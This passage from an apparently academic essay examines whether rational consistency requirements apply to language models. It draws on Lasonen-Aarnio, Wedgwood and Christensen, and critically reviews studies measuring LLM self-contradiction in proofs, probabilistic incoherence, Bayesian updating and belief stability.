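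A language model's weights correspond roughly to the doctor's skill. Its shape might include the sampling temperature and whether it can write out its reasoning, and its situation might include the question and any accompanying documents. The line between shape and situation is less clear for a model, because its context can contain parts of both. A misleading document is an outside obstacle, like fog, but the context also contains the model's own earlier mistakes, which can affect everything it does next, much as tiredness affects the doctor.

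We also have to decide which conditions a competent agent should be able to handle. A competent driver can handle rain but need not be able to drive through an earthquake. People word their questions to chatbots in many different ways, so unusual phrasing is more like rain, a condition that a competent chatbot should be able to handle.

### Lasonen-Aarnio's alternative to structural requirements

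In *Coherence as Competence*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2021) replaces coherence requirements with competence. She argues that the requirements poorly explain why incoherent people seem irrational in a distinct and blatant way, though philosophers often defend them as explaining this.

Lasonen-Aarnio's character Ace believes both a claim and its negation, but he has no way of knowing that he believes the negation, so he finds no conflict when he examines his beliefs. Another character, Di, believes that the sentence "This sentence is false" is both true and false, because she has concluded after careful study that some contradictions are true. Both break a ban on contradictory beliefs, but neither seems blatantly irrational. John Broome allows an exception for people who think that the claim is special. Lasonen-Aarnio replies that every other structural requirement would then need similar exceptions,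 because for any incoherent combination of attitudes, someone could believe that it was rational in their own case.

People can also seem blatantly irrational without breaking the familiar requirements. Suppose Al believes that the New York Times has reported a claim and that there is no reason to distrust the report. He considers whether the claim is true and still doesn't believe it. The report doesn't logically entail the claim, so Al hasn't contradicted himself, but he is ignoring an obvious reason to believe it.

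Lasonen-Aarnio looks at the dispositions people display. She imagines testing a candidate lifeguard in a simulation so realistic that he takes it for a real pool. He sees a swimmer showing the classic signs of drowning and doesn't move. When he learns about the test, he objects that nobody was drowning. That is true, but no human could respond to every real emergency while ignoring perfect imitations. Whatever kept him still in the simulation would also keep him still at a real pool. Security workers who miss realistic fake bombs fail in the same way.

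She thinks beliefs resemble such simulations. A false belief looks just like knowledge to the person who has it, so people can't have a policy of taking only their true beliefs into account. Someone who knows that it is raining has a conclusive and conspicuous reason not to believe that it is dry. Anyone who believes both that it is raining and that it is dry shows a disposition to ignore reasons of this kind, which is bad even if the belief about the rain is false.

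The doctor's case works the same way. Suppose the drug manual contained a misprint, and the child really did need 1,000 mg. The doctor's answer would then be right, but the lapse that produced it would lead her to poison children whenever the manual was correct.

Lasonen-Aarnio would still criticize the lifeguard even if he was having an exceptionally bad day and rarely acted like that. A disposition can be local, appearing only in certain company, for example. So a generally competent person can display a bad disposition on a particular occasion, as the doctor seems to have done.

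For language models, this account distinguishes two kinds of mistake that look alike. Suppose a model asked about the child's dose answers "100 mg" with probability 0.98 and "1,000 mg" with probability 0.02. When sampling produces the wrong answer, the model is still exercising a disposition that gives the right answer 98 per cent of the time. Another model gives the wrong dose whenever the user states the weight after the dose per kilogram. That model has a bad disposition, no matter how few users write their questions in that order.

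The account is less secure where it relies on some reasons being conspicuous. Lasonen-Aarnio allows that whether a reason is conspicuous may depend on what we expect of the people we are judging. Our expectations come from experience with human beings, but a chatbot that can prove a difficult theorem may fail at something children find easy. Its failure may look blatant to us even if the task was hard for the system. Her idea of feasibility is a better guide. We can ask whether developers could build a model that avoided the error without losing more important abilities.

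If she is right, a model with inconsistent beliefs is open to criticism because it displays a disposition to ignore reasons, not because any rule forbids inconsistency as such. Competence is then central to the question, since an agent's failure to respond to reasons can count against it only if it is capable of responding to them.

### When competence comes and goes

A language model's competence varies with wording and context, much as a doctor's varies with sleep. Three accounts of what happens to the requirement when competence drops seem worth considering.

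On the simplest account, an agent who lacks the competence is still bound by the requirement and fails to meet it. The doctor ought not to believe all three of her notes, and her tiredness at most excuses her. Wedgwood's definition can support this account: you are rationally required to do something if you do it in every available possibility in which you think as rationally as you can. A possibility is available if you could bring it about by using your capacities, even if that would be very difficult. On his weakest reading of "available", perfectly rational thought is always available, so the doctor is required to spot the conflict however tired she is. This account also explains how people can be irrational through incompetence, which would be impossible if incompetence cancelled the requirement.

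The main objection is that if competence makes no difference, it is hard to see why the requirement applies to the doctor and not to a pocket calculator with a faulty chip. A defender can reply that an agent needs some competence to be subject to the requirement, but not at every moment. That seems sensible, though it leaves open how much competence is needed. Lasonen-Aarnio would add that the appeal to excuses weakens the case for structural requirements. Philosophers introduced them to explain why certain people seem blatantly irrational, and they explain less if many people break them without seeming irrational.

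One could instead say that the requirement holds only where the agent is competent. It seems unfair to demand what someone can't do, and we don't call a four-year-old irrational for having inconsistent beliefs about fractions. Wedgwood allows stronger readings of "available", on which fewer possibilities count and rationality demands less. He suggests that the speaker's context may determine which reading applies. A chatbot might then be required to be consistent in short calculations, but not about clauses scattered through a long contract.

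This seems to reward incompetence. The doctor could escape the requirement by staying awake for another night, and a company could exempt its model by training it badly. The requirement might also be impossible to break, because each mistake would show that competence was missing at that moment. To avoid this, we have to judge competence over many similar occasions. If the doctor gets 98 out of 100 doses right on night shifts, she is competent on night shifts, and her two mistakes break the requirement.

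Sosa's distinctions raise a further problem for this position, because the tired doctor has the basic skill but lacks the complete competence. Basic skill seems the better test of whether the requirement applies to her. She knows she is tired and can ask a colleague to check her figures, so it would be odd if her tiredness released her from the requirement.

A more sceptical view is that an ability which fails under trivial changes was never competence. A pupil who knows that 17 × 3 is 51 but doesn't know what 3 × 17 is has memorised an answer and can't multiply. The forum post *We Shouldn’t Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* argues that nothing in pre-training directly promotes rationality, so a language model behaves rationally only by emulating rationality it has seen elsewhere. This makes its rationality brittle, since the model may start emulating something else. Together, these views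 imply that a chatbot is arational even in conversations where all its answers are consistent.

Applied strictly, however, the sceptical view would deny that people are competent too. A doctor may make arithmetic errors after a bad night, but nobody concludes that she never learned to multiply. We also need a standard for which changes to an input count as trivial. Turning a page upside down leaves its text unchanged but slows most readers badly. Rewording a question may preserve its meaning but give a language model a very different sequence of tokens. As for the forum post, Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from a model's pre-training on text prediction that it can only predict text. The training goal doesn't fully describe what the trained system does.

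The reader with the upside-down page succeeds because she can read, though the odd angle interferes with that ability, whereas the pupil succeeds because he remembers one fact. If a model's correct answers come from a general procedure that certain prompts disrupt, the requirement applies to it, and it fails as the tired doctor does. If the answers come from remembered patterns, the sceptic is right about that model, at least for that kind of reasoning.

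### Doubting one's own reasoning

Even a fairly competent agent will sometimes see inconsistencies that aren't there. Suppose that 5 per cent of the sets of claims a model examines are inconsistent. The model flags 90 per cent of these, and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the consistent sets. Out of 1,000 sets, we should expect:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 45 | 5 | 50 |
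| Consistent | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flags are correct, or about 32 per cent, even though the model judges nine out of ten sets correctly. False alarms outnumber correct flags because consistent sets are so much more common than inconsistent ones. If the model gave up a claim every time it flagged a set, it would disturb 95 consistent sets to repair 45 inconsistent ones.

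The philosopher David Christensen discusses this kind of doubt in "Higher-Order Evidence" (2010), using the example of a medical resident who diagnoses a patient and prescribes a treatment. A nurse then tells him that he has been awake for 36 hours. He knows that people in his condition often make mistakes, so he becomes less confident of his diagnosis until he can recheck his thinking. The nurse has given him evidence about his own reasoning rather than about the patient.

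Christensen thinks the resident should lose confidence even if his reasoning was flawless. Wedgwood's view of the reasoner who has taken a drug implies, by contrast, that a model that has correctly derived a contradiction can rely on its derivation, whatever its record with other sets. This is hard to accept if the model can't tell its good derivations from its bad ones, because its record is then the best evidence it has about whether it was right to flag the latest set as inconsistent.

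How much a model should doubt a flag depends on the kind of case, because the 32 per cent figure is an average for all its flags. The contradiction between "whales have hair" and "whales have no hair" takes one step to see, and the false alarm rate for such simple cases may be close to zero. The proportion of inconsistent sets also matters. If it were 30 per cent instead of 5 per cent, the same model's flags would be right about 79 per cent of the time.

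A doubtful flag gives the model good reason to check again, but only weak reason to revise. Before the model examines a set, the odds that it is inconsistent are 1 to 19. The model flags 90 per cent of inconsistent sets and 10 per cent of consistent ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by nine, to 9 to 19, which is the 32 per cent in the example. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also finds a conflict, the odds rise to 81 to 19, or 81 per cent. A third such result raises the probability to about 97 per cent.

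These gains disappear if the checks aren't independent. A model that rereads its own argument may repeat its mistake, and if it always repeats its verdict, a second flag leaves the probability at 32 per cent. It does better to check in a different way. Finding one possible situation in which all the claims are true proves that they are consistent, while a short derivation of a contradiction, with each step open to inspection, can show that they are not. Similarly, instead of rereading her notes, the sleepless doctor can divide 1,000 by 20 and see that her dose would be 50 mg per kg.

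### Performance and competence in language models

Psychologists and linguists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion, from the underlying competence. Millière and Buckner apply the distinction to language models and warn that performance can overstate or understate competence. A model may do well on a test because the questions were in its training text, or because a superficial feature of the questions correlates with the right answers. It may also do badly for reasons unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure.

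A model that has memorised the puzzle about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers may correctly answer that they weigh the same. If it gives the same answer when asked about two kilograms of feathers and one of metal, its earlier success was no sign of competence with weights. Conversely, a model that miscalculates a long sum when it must answer immediately may get it right once it can write down the steps.

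Unstable performance doesn't by itself show that competence is missing, because people's reasoning also depends on its subject. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. In a logical task that involves choosing cards to test a rule, they do better when the rule concerns underage drinking than when it concerns letters and numbers. Millière and Buckner cite a 2024 study by Lampinen and others that found similar effects in language models.

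The comparison doesn't show whether the causes are similar. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network. Millière and Buckner describe work on a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It learned to follow chains of assignments in simple programs, such as "a = 5, b = a". Early in training it used shallow shortcuts, but it later developed a general mechanism that worked for any variables and values. Developers don't train ordinary language models on such tidy tasks, so the result shows only that this kind of network can learn a general procedure.

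In a 2025 study that Millière and Buckner also cite, Kim and others found evidence that language models can form a general mechanism for solving syllogisms, which are arguments like the one from mammals to hairy whales. But knowledge about the world, stored elsewhere in the network, can override this mechanism when that knowledge conflicts with the logic of the argument. Such a model resembles the tired doctor more than Tom with his crossing-out method, because it has the relevant ability but something else interferes with it.

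These findings count against the argument in *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) that if language models think at all, they probably do so only by association, without rationality. A purely associative mind moves from one thought to the next without treating either as a reason for the other, so its contradictions would be arational. A mechanism that handles syllogisms in the same way whatever they are about doesn't look like mere association. Still, the mechanism may account for only a small part of what a model writes, and the rest could be purely associative.

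### When odd behaviour needs a different kind of explanation

Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, ask how impressive models can behave in apparently irrational ways. They point out that social scientists have long faced a similar puzzle about the strange behaviour of people in other cultures. Lukes, in *Some problems about rationality*, asks what attitude an anthropologist should take to beliefs that seem irrational at first sight. The anthropologist can accept that they are irrational and try to explain how people came to hold them and why the beliefs survive criticism. Or she can assume that they will make sense once she understands them better.

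The anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard studied the Azande of central Africa in the 1920s. They believed that sons inherit witchcraft from their fathers. Evans-Pritchard argued that a single proven witch would therefore make his whole clan witches, since its members were all related through the male line. The Azande saw the point but did not accept the conclusion or revise their beliefs. Evans-Pritchard thought their indifference was irrational. *Zande Sorites* (2014) contrasts them with Frege, who gave up deep commitments after Russell's letter. But it argues that Evans-Pritchard's reasoning was a sorites, like the argument that removes grains from a heap one at a time and concludes that a single grain is still a heap. Each step looks safe, and a sensible person may reject the conclusion without being able to say which step is wrong.

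The Azande might thus have been competent reasoners faced with a bad argument. The same might be true of a chatbot that refuses to revise when a user says it has contradicted itself. It may have understood the question differently from the user, or it may be right to distrust a step in the user's argument.

But charity has limits. Browning and Theunissen argue that pragmatic and pluralist approaches from the social sciences help us see when behaviour really is irrational and better explained in non-rational terms. A pluralist can use different kinds of explanation for different behaviour, and a pragmatist chooses among them by what they help us do. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a child. If it relied on an out-of-date manual, we can explain its answer by its reasons, and showing it the current manual should correct it. If the answer changes only when the user adds a blank line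 to the question, no reason explains the change, and we will predict the chatbot's behaviour better by studying how it processes text.

A non-rational explanation for one mistake doesn't release an agent from the requirement to be consistent. The doctor wrote 1,000 mg because she was short of sleep, but she is still open to rational criticism, since on most days she writes down a dose because it follows from the child's weight. If quirks of formatting explained a chatbot's correct doses as well as its wrong ones, the chatbot would be faulty, as a set of scales can be, but not irrational.

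## How stable language models' reasoning is across contexts

A language model's mistake doesn't by itself show whether the model lacks an ability or failed to use it. Suppose a model gets a child's dose right when the question gives the weight first and wrong when it gives the weight last. The model may lack the ability and have guessed right the first time. It may have the ability but fail to use it when the weight comes last. Or the wording may make no difference, and the model may make occasional mistakes because its answers are randomly sampled.

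Researchers can usually tell these explanations apart by asking both versions many times in fresh conversations. The results might look like this:

| Explanation | Right answers in 100, weight first | Right answers in 100, weight last |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | 22 | 19 |
| The second wording fails to trigger the ability | 98 | 35 |
| Sampling causes occasional slips | 80 | 80 |

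If a researcher asked each version only once, the model in the last row would get one right and the other wrong 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and she might attribute the difference to the wording. Low scores on both versions can also mislead, because a model that gives the same "wrong" answer every time may be answering a different interpretation of the question from the marker's.

### Proofs with steps that the same model rejects

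*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tests whether models stand by their own inferences. It starts from the idea that answering one question can create obligations about how to answer another. A positive obligation requires a particular answer. If a model says that Paris is the capital of France, it must answer "France" when asked whether Paris is in France, Portugal or Venezuela. A negative obligation only rules an answer out. For example, a model that has judged a proof incorrect must not offer that proof as its own solution. These obligations hold only between compatible questions, so a sarcastic answer doesn't bind a model when it is answering sincerely.

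To measure how well a model meets its negative obligations, they take the share f of its outputs in one task that conflict with at least one of its judgements in another. Their epistemic stability index is then

ESI = 1 − log(1 + 5f) / log 6

The index is 1 if no outputs conflict and 0 if they all do. Because it uses a logarithm, the first few conflicts lower it the most. If 10 per cent of the outputs conflict, for example, it falls to 0.77.

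Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave nine leading models 300 problems in propositional logic and asked for proofs in a simple notation that a program could check. They took one invalid step from each proof with a logical error and asked the model that wrote it whether the step's conclusion followed from its premises. In all 928 cases, the model correctly answered that it didn't and gave a counterexample. Every model's average difficulty rating for these questions was below 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

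The errors were elementary. In one proof, GPT-5.2 inferred A15 from "A16 or A15", which is like inferring that it is snowing from "it is raining or snowing". Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred A4 from A10 and "if A4 then A10". Yet in over a dozen problems, the same model recognised that the formulas encoded a puzzle about colouring the points of a network, and reasoned about the network instead.

| Model | Proofs with an error the model later recognised | Share of 300 | ESI |
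|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 41% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 114 | 38% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Grok 4 | 82 | 27% | 0.52 |
| o3 | 79 | 26% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 0.62 |

A random proof by GPT-5.2 has a 58 in 300 chance, or 19 per cent, of conflicting with the model's own judgements. Arkoudas and Batzoglou put the chance at nearly 40 per cent because they read the index as a probability, which it is not, since it involves a logarithm. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are more likely than not to contradict themselves in a given proof, though Arkoudas and Batzoglou similarly say this of more than half of the models.

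The plain shares have limits too. The researchers asked only about invalid steps, so they would have missed any valid step that a model used in a proof but would reject on its own. A model can also avoid conflicts by not writing a proof. For example, o3 often returned an empty one, which makes it look more stable than it would if it had tried. A model that endorsed the same fallacies in both settings would also score a perfect 1.

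The counterexamples show that these models can judge single inferences. It is less clear whether writing a proof interferes with that ability or the models just slip at random. GPT-5.2 made an error in about 0.9 per cent of its lines, and its proofs averaged about 50 lines. If errors were independent, about 37 per cent of proofs of that length would contain at least one, but only 19 per cent did, and those averaged more than two errors each. The errors therefore cluster, which suggests that certain problems, or certain things the model has already written, make mistakes more likely. Some of the clustering may only reflect differences in length, since a longer proof has more lines in which an error can occur.

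A better control would be to stop a proof just before the bad step and sample the next line 100 times. If the same error appeared in most runs, something in the context would be suppressing the ability. If it appeared only once or twice, the original error was probably noise. Replacing the earlier lines with irrelevant ones of the same length would show whether the content of the proof matters or only the amount of text.

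Newer models did better at writing proofs. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the share of proofs with a recognised error fell from 53 to 19 per cent, and the error rate per line fell from 4.0 to 0.9 per cent. Gemini's results were more mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro made errors in about half as many proofs as Gemini 3 Pro, but the error rate per line was about 2.5 per cent for both.

A model can become better at avoiding bad steps in proofs without becoming better at spotting them. The researchers corrupted 53 of 300 finished proofs and asked models to check all 300. The newest GPT model, GPT-5.2, judged 84 per cent correctly, compared with 87 per cent for GPT-5 and 89 per cent for GPT-5.1, differences about as large as the margin of error. Gemini did improve, from 76 per cent in version 2.5 to 96 per cent in version 3.1.

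Arkoudas and Batzoglou contrast the models with people, arguing that a competent mathematician would hardly ever make such mistakes and that a beginner would make them in both settings because she didn't know better. They offer this as a general observation rather than an experimental result, and it leaves out people who know better but still make mistakes. A sleep-deprived doctor, for example, makes elementary mistakes that she would recognise at once if someone showed them to her separately, and the models' errors look more like hers than like a beginner's.

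### The order of the premises

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that the order of premises affected what models inferred, even though order makes no difference to what follows from the premises. The study used a theory on which people reason by keeping several possible answers to a question in mind and dropping those that seem not to match new information. This is efficient, but people sometimes drop an answer too early.

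One example has two premises. The first is that either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. The second is that Sally has a king. In earlier research, 60 per cent of people said it follows that Mary has an ace. It doesn't, because Sally could also have a king if John has a queen and a third player has a jack, and in that case Mary may have no ace.

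Richardson and colleagues generated 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy, presented them as stories about subjects such as alchemists, and asked 38 models what, if anything, followed. These dated from 2023 to spring 2025, so the results describe older models. On average, 41 per cent of a model's answers were logically correct. Models that users preferred in head-to-head comparisons were no more accurate on these problems than the others, but their errors were somewhat more likely to be the ones that the theory predicts for people (a correlation of 0.36).

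Reversing the order of the premises turned 68 per cent of GPT-4.5's fallacies into correct answers, 50 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 37 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. People show similar effects.

These percentages don't separate the effect of reversing the order from the effect of asking again. Suppose a model commits a fallacy on every problem with probability 0.6, whatever the order, and otherwise answers correctly. If we take the problems where it committed a fallacy and ask them again in the same order, it will get about 40 per cent right. The published significance scores also match a comparison between the original fallacies and those that remained after reversal, which would leave out any new fallacies that the reversed order produced. The right control is to ask each problem many times in both orders and compare the total number of fallacies in each.

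Until someone does that, the study is stronger evidence that models and people make similar errors than it is that order affects models. A person who wrongly concludes that Mary must have an ace is still subject to rational requirements, so similar mistakes by a model are no reason to exempt it from them.

### Knowing a medical rule and applying it

*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) tried to separate what models know from how well they reason with it. It tested six models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, on four kinds of clinical inference. In one example, a woman with diabetes and severe kidney disease takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. The model has to say whether this entails, contradicts or leaves open the statement that the treatment should control her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys.

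Each case came with true-or-false questions about the knowledge it required. For the woman on metformin, one question was whether the dose was contraindicated because severe kidney disease greatly increases the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid. The models answered 92 per cent of these questions correctly, but only 25 per cent of the main questions. On questions that required combining a drug, a dose and a patient's condition, they averaged 4 per cent.

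Sampling noise can't explain most of this. Jullien and colleagues put each question to each model ten times, and on average 87 per cent of the answers matched the most common one. They conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but lack the structured representations needed to use it. One answer about the woman on metformin supports this conclusion, since it discussed the drug's usual benefits but not the danger that her kidney disease created.

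However, some of the answers marked as errors may have been reasonable. In the answer key, the information about the woman contradicts the statement about benefits. But a drug can be too dangerous to prescribe and still lower someone's blood sugar, so a model that answers "neutral" may have understood the danger. The key is also questionable for cases about cause and effect. In one, 8 of 20 wounds had healed two weeks after treatment, with no comparison group. The paper describes "neutral" as the correct response to the claim that the treatment speeds healing, but its template for such cases labels them contradictions.

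The pattern of scores adds to this doubt. When the models reasoned before answering, o3 scored zero on both the combination questions and those about a patient's overall risk, while Llama 3.2, with only 3 billion parameters, scored 10 and 27 per cent. Such a small model is unlikely to reason better about medicine than o3. More likely, o3 consistently interpreted the labels in a way that didn't match the answer key, while the smaller model's answers varied enough to match it sometimes.

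The comparison between the two kinds of question isn't quite fair either, because the true-or-false questions name the danger and the models only have to agree. A good control would be to explain the three labels with worked examples and then ask whether the prescription was safe, without mentioning kidneys or acid. If the models identified the danger, they would be able to apply the rule, and the original format would have failed to prompt them to. If they still missed it, the failure to apply the rule would be real. Because there are only ten cases of each kind, it would also help to have clinicians answer the same questions, to see how often they agree with the answer key.

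### Dutch books

Credences, like inferences, can vary with context. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) describes a system that gives a probability of 0.7 that a claim has support and 0.6 that it lacks support. Suppose the system uses these probabilities to price bets that pay $100, and buys one bet for $70 and the other for $60. Exactly one of them will pay, so the system loses $30 whether or not the claim has support. This Dutch book needs only two bets, whereas the one about the whale in the bay needed three, because there the probabilities of two species were inconsistent with the probability that the whale was one or the other.

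Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use such bets to measure incoherence. They calculate the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities, and divide it by the total amount the bets could pay. In the two-bet example, this is $30 out of $200, or 0.15. It is also the minimum by which at least one probability must change to make the two coherent, since lowering each by 0.15 gives 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1. The measure doesn't use actual outcomes, so a forecaster who was certain that every share would rise by exactly 150 per cent would be perfectly coherent.

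Researchers showed 15 models a share's daily returns over 60 days and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a given range. For each of 100 pairs of share and date from late 2025, they asked 14 questions, each in a separate session. The questions covered four ranges and every combination of two or three of them. Some of the models had training data that ran past December 2025.

Every model was incoherent, but to very different degrees. The average guaranteed profit was about 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. In the two-bet example, profits of this size would mean that GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1.004, and Mistral Small 3.2's to 1.4. The models differed far less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent models were usually more accurate.

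Coherence depended heavily on what else was in the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B became slightly more coherent when Andrews and Sarkar told it how often past returns had fallen in each range. It became much less coherent when they told it to count those returns itself and then apply its judgement, although the counts alone would have given coherent probabilities. Naming the company or adding a news headline also reduced coherence, and irrelevant details could increase incoherence tenfold.

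Questions that linked two shares or several days also led to more incoherence. Part of this increase comes from the measure itself, because adding a question can never reduce what a gambler could exploit. But the models were also less coherent when the researchers made the logical connections among the questions richer without adding more questions.

GPT-OSS-120B is nearly coherent with one prompt and much less so with another, so it seems to have an ability to answer coherently that some contexts disrupt. The small incoherence that remains with the better prompt is harder to interpret because it could come from random variation. If a model's answers vary at random around 0.55 for a claim and 0.45 for its negation, a single pair will rarely add up to exactly 1, even though the averages do.

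### Separating noise from incoherence

Li and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, on 160 texts with three possible labels each. For example, a passage might imply a statement, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked how probable it was that the label applied and how probable it was that it didn't. They asked every question twice and used the differences between the two answers to each question to work out how incoherent a perfectly coherent system with the same random variation would appear.

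The sum of Jev's two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times as much as noise would explain, so most of the incoherence was systematic. Jev was least coherent where it was uncertain. It gave too much probability to statements that a particular label applied, and its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average.

They also tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, with its written reasoning switched off. When they read credences from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token, the model's credences in a statement and its negation missed a total of 1 by 0.293 on average, and the model rejected both in 196 of 480 pairs. When they asked it to write down a probability instead, the average miss was 0.122. The model and questions were the same, so much of the incoherence depended on how they measured credence. This is a problem for Hofweber and colleagues'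 formula, which also takes a model's credence from the probabilities of assenting and dissenting. One can therefore test a claim that a model's credences are incoherent by measuring them in at least two ways and seeing whether the incoherence remains.

People do fairly well on the simplest of these tests. According to psychological research that Li and colleagues cite, people's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to about 1, but those for three or more alternatives add up to more than 1. Jev makes the same mistake with three or more alternatives. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for claims and their negations were almost perfectly coherent.

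That would be a clear improvement on the early chatbots. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) reported that ChatGPT failed to recognise when sentences meant the same thing and was therefore open to Dutch books. But the tests differed, and Qwen3.8-27B, a much more recent model, can still fail badly when it has to answer immediately.

### Updating on new information

A model's credences can be coherent at one moment and still change in the wrong way when it receives new evidence. Under Bayes' theorem, evidence that is eight times as likely on one hypothesis as on another should multiply the odds of the first against the second by eight.

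*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models' token probabilities change as the theorem requires. In one case, the hypotheses are that a speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that he prefers reading social observers. The researchers calculated the expected change in the odds by comparing the probability the model assigned to this preference after a mention of Austen with the probability it assigned after a mention of Shakespeare. They then measured how much the odds actually changed when the preference came first.

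Across 6,460 such comparisons, expected and actual changes were positively correlated in every model, and more strongly in larger ones. For two Llama 3 models, the correlation was 0.66 at about 1 billion parameters and 0.74 at 8 billion. Newer models weren't necessarily better than older ones of similar size, as GPT-2, with 1.6 billion parameters, scored 0.595 and the newer Falcon 3, with 1.7 billion, scored 0.594.

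All the models changed their credences too little. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's changes, measured in log odds, averaged about 46 per cent of what they should have been. At that rate, evidence that should multiply the odds by 8 multiplies them by only about 2.6, so a model that started with even odds would end up with a credence of 0.72 instead of 0.89.

Imran and colleagues read the probabilities directly from the network, so sampling noise did not affect the result. But the shortfall may have more to do with predicting words than with weighing evidence, since it was larger when the phrase that expressed the evidence was an improbable piece of text. They could test this by phrasing the same evidence in several ways and checking whether the shortfall changes. They also tested only pre-trained models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which have no beliefs to update if Hofweber and colleagues'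 argument is right. The study shows how coherence grows with size in these small models, but it did not test today's fine-tuned models.

### How firmly a belief stands among others

A language model can be equally confident in two claims even though one of the beliefs is more easily upset. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. They measure a belief's stability by supposing, one at a time, that each of the model's other claims is true, leaving out those it disbelieves. The stability is the proportion of these claims for which the model's confidence in the belief would stay above the threshold for belief. If it would stay above the threshold for eight out of ten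 claims, the belief's stability is 0.8.

They estimated these credences with classifiers trained on the models' internal representations, using both affirmative and negated sentences. The 12 open models came out between February 2024 and March 2025. In the typical model, average stability was 0.88 for beliefs about where cities are, 0.74 for definitions of words, and 0.71 for beliefs about what drugs treat. Neither the number of parameters nor the number of layers was consistently related to stability, which is evidence against the idea that models simply become more stable as they grow.

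The absolute scores depend on how the credences are estimated. Most of the suppositions are irrelevant to the belief being tested (supposing that one city is in India shouldn't change a model's belief about where another city is), so a score of 0.71 seems to show that irrelevant claims often disturb a model's beliefs. But when Dies and colleagues estimated the credences without the probability that a conditional statement is neither true nor false, the scores clustered near 1. Both methods tended to rank beliefs in the same order, which makes it more plausible that some beliefs are more fragile than others, but doesn't show how fragile any of them is.

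### From credences to behaviour

Dies and colleagues tested whether these internal differences show up in what a model does. They paired beliefs that had similar credences but different stability and asked the model whether each was true. A user then disagreed three times, a kind of pressure that Sokol and colleagues had used to make models give up obvious truths. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the effects were small. Only 11 of the 36 were clearly greater than zero, and one was clearly in the opposite direction.

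The measure of movement also counts any change in the model's support for its first answer, so a model that became more confident when challenged would look as unstable as one that abandoned that answer. The answers might also shift just because the conversation got longer. The researchers could test this by comparing the challenges with neutral requests to answer again.

Decisions test stability more directly than challenges do. Many automated systems act when a model's probability passes a threshold. Qwen3.8-27B tends to reject both a statement and its negation, so in such a system the action would depend on which of the two it was asked about. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, strong models' decisions depended less on the form of the question than weaker models' decisions did. The stability of decisions therefore seems to improve with capability, although the stability of beliefs did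 not in the older and smaller models that Dies and colleagues tested.

Even a strong model can state one probability and then act on another, for either of two reasons. Its credence may have changed between the question and the decision, as often happened in Smolin and Wilder's further experiment when a model wrote new reasoning about the same case. Or its credence may have stayed the same but had no influence on the decision. To tell these apart, we could let the model reason once, copy that reasoning into many fresh conversations, and ask for a probability in half of them and a decision in the other half. Averaging over the copies would remove most of the sampling noise. If the probabilities and decisions agreed for each piece of reasoning but differed from one piece to the next, the model would be acting on its credences, but those credences would last only as long as the reasoning that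 produced them stayed in context.

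## What resolving an inconsistency would involve for a language model

Someone who decides that whales have hair after all will usually still think so the next day, but a language model that reaches the same conclusion in one conversation may contradict it in the next, because its weights have not changed. So we need to ask what counts as resolving an inconsistency, and whether the model or somebody else does it.

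### Becoming consistent by reasoning

John Broome distinguishes rationality from reasoning. For him, rationality is a condition of the mind at a time, in which a person's attitudes fit together. Reasoning is an activity in which she brings the contents of some of her attitudes to mind and forms a new attitude from them, guided by a rule that seems right to her. A person can be consistent without having reasoned, for example because she has never formed a view about whether whales have hair. Broome asks whether people can also make themselves rational by reasoning.

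*A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2019) formalizes Broome's account. Let C be the set of all a person's attitudes. A rule of reasoning adds a certain attitude to C if C already contains certain others. Rules never remove attitudes, because Broome denies that reasoning can end in the absence of an attitude. Dietrich and colleagues prove that reasoning can satisfy requirements of the form "if you have these attitudes, have this one too", but never requirements that forbid a combination of attitudes. If C contains all three whale beliefs, it will still contain them whatever attitudes she adds.

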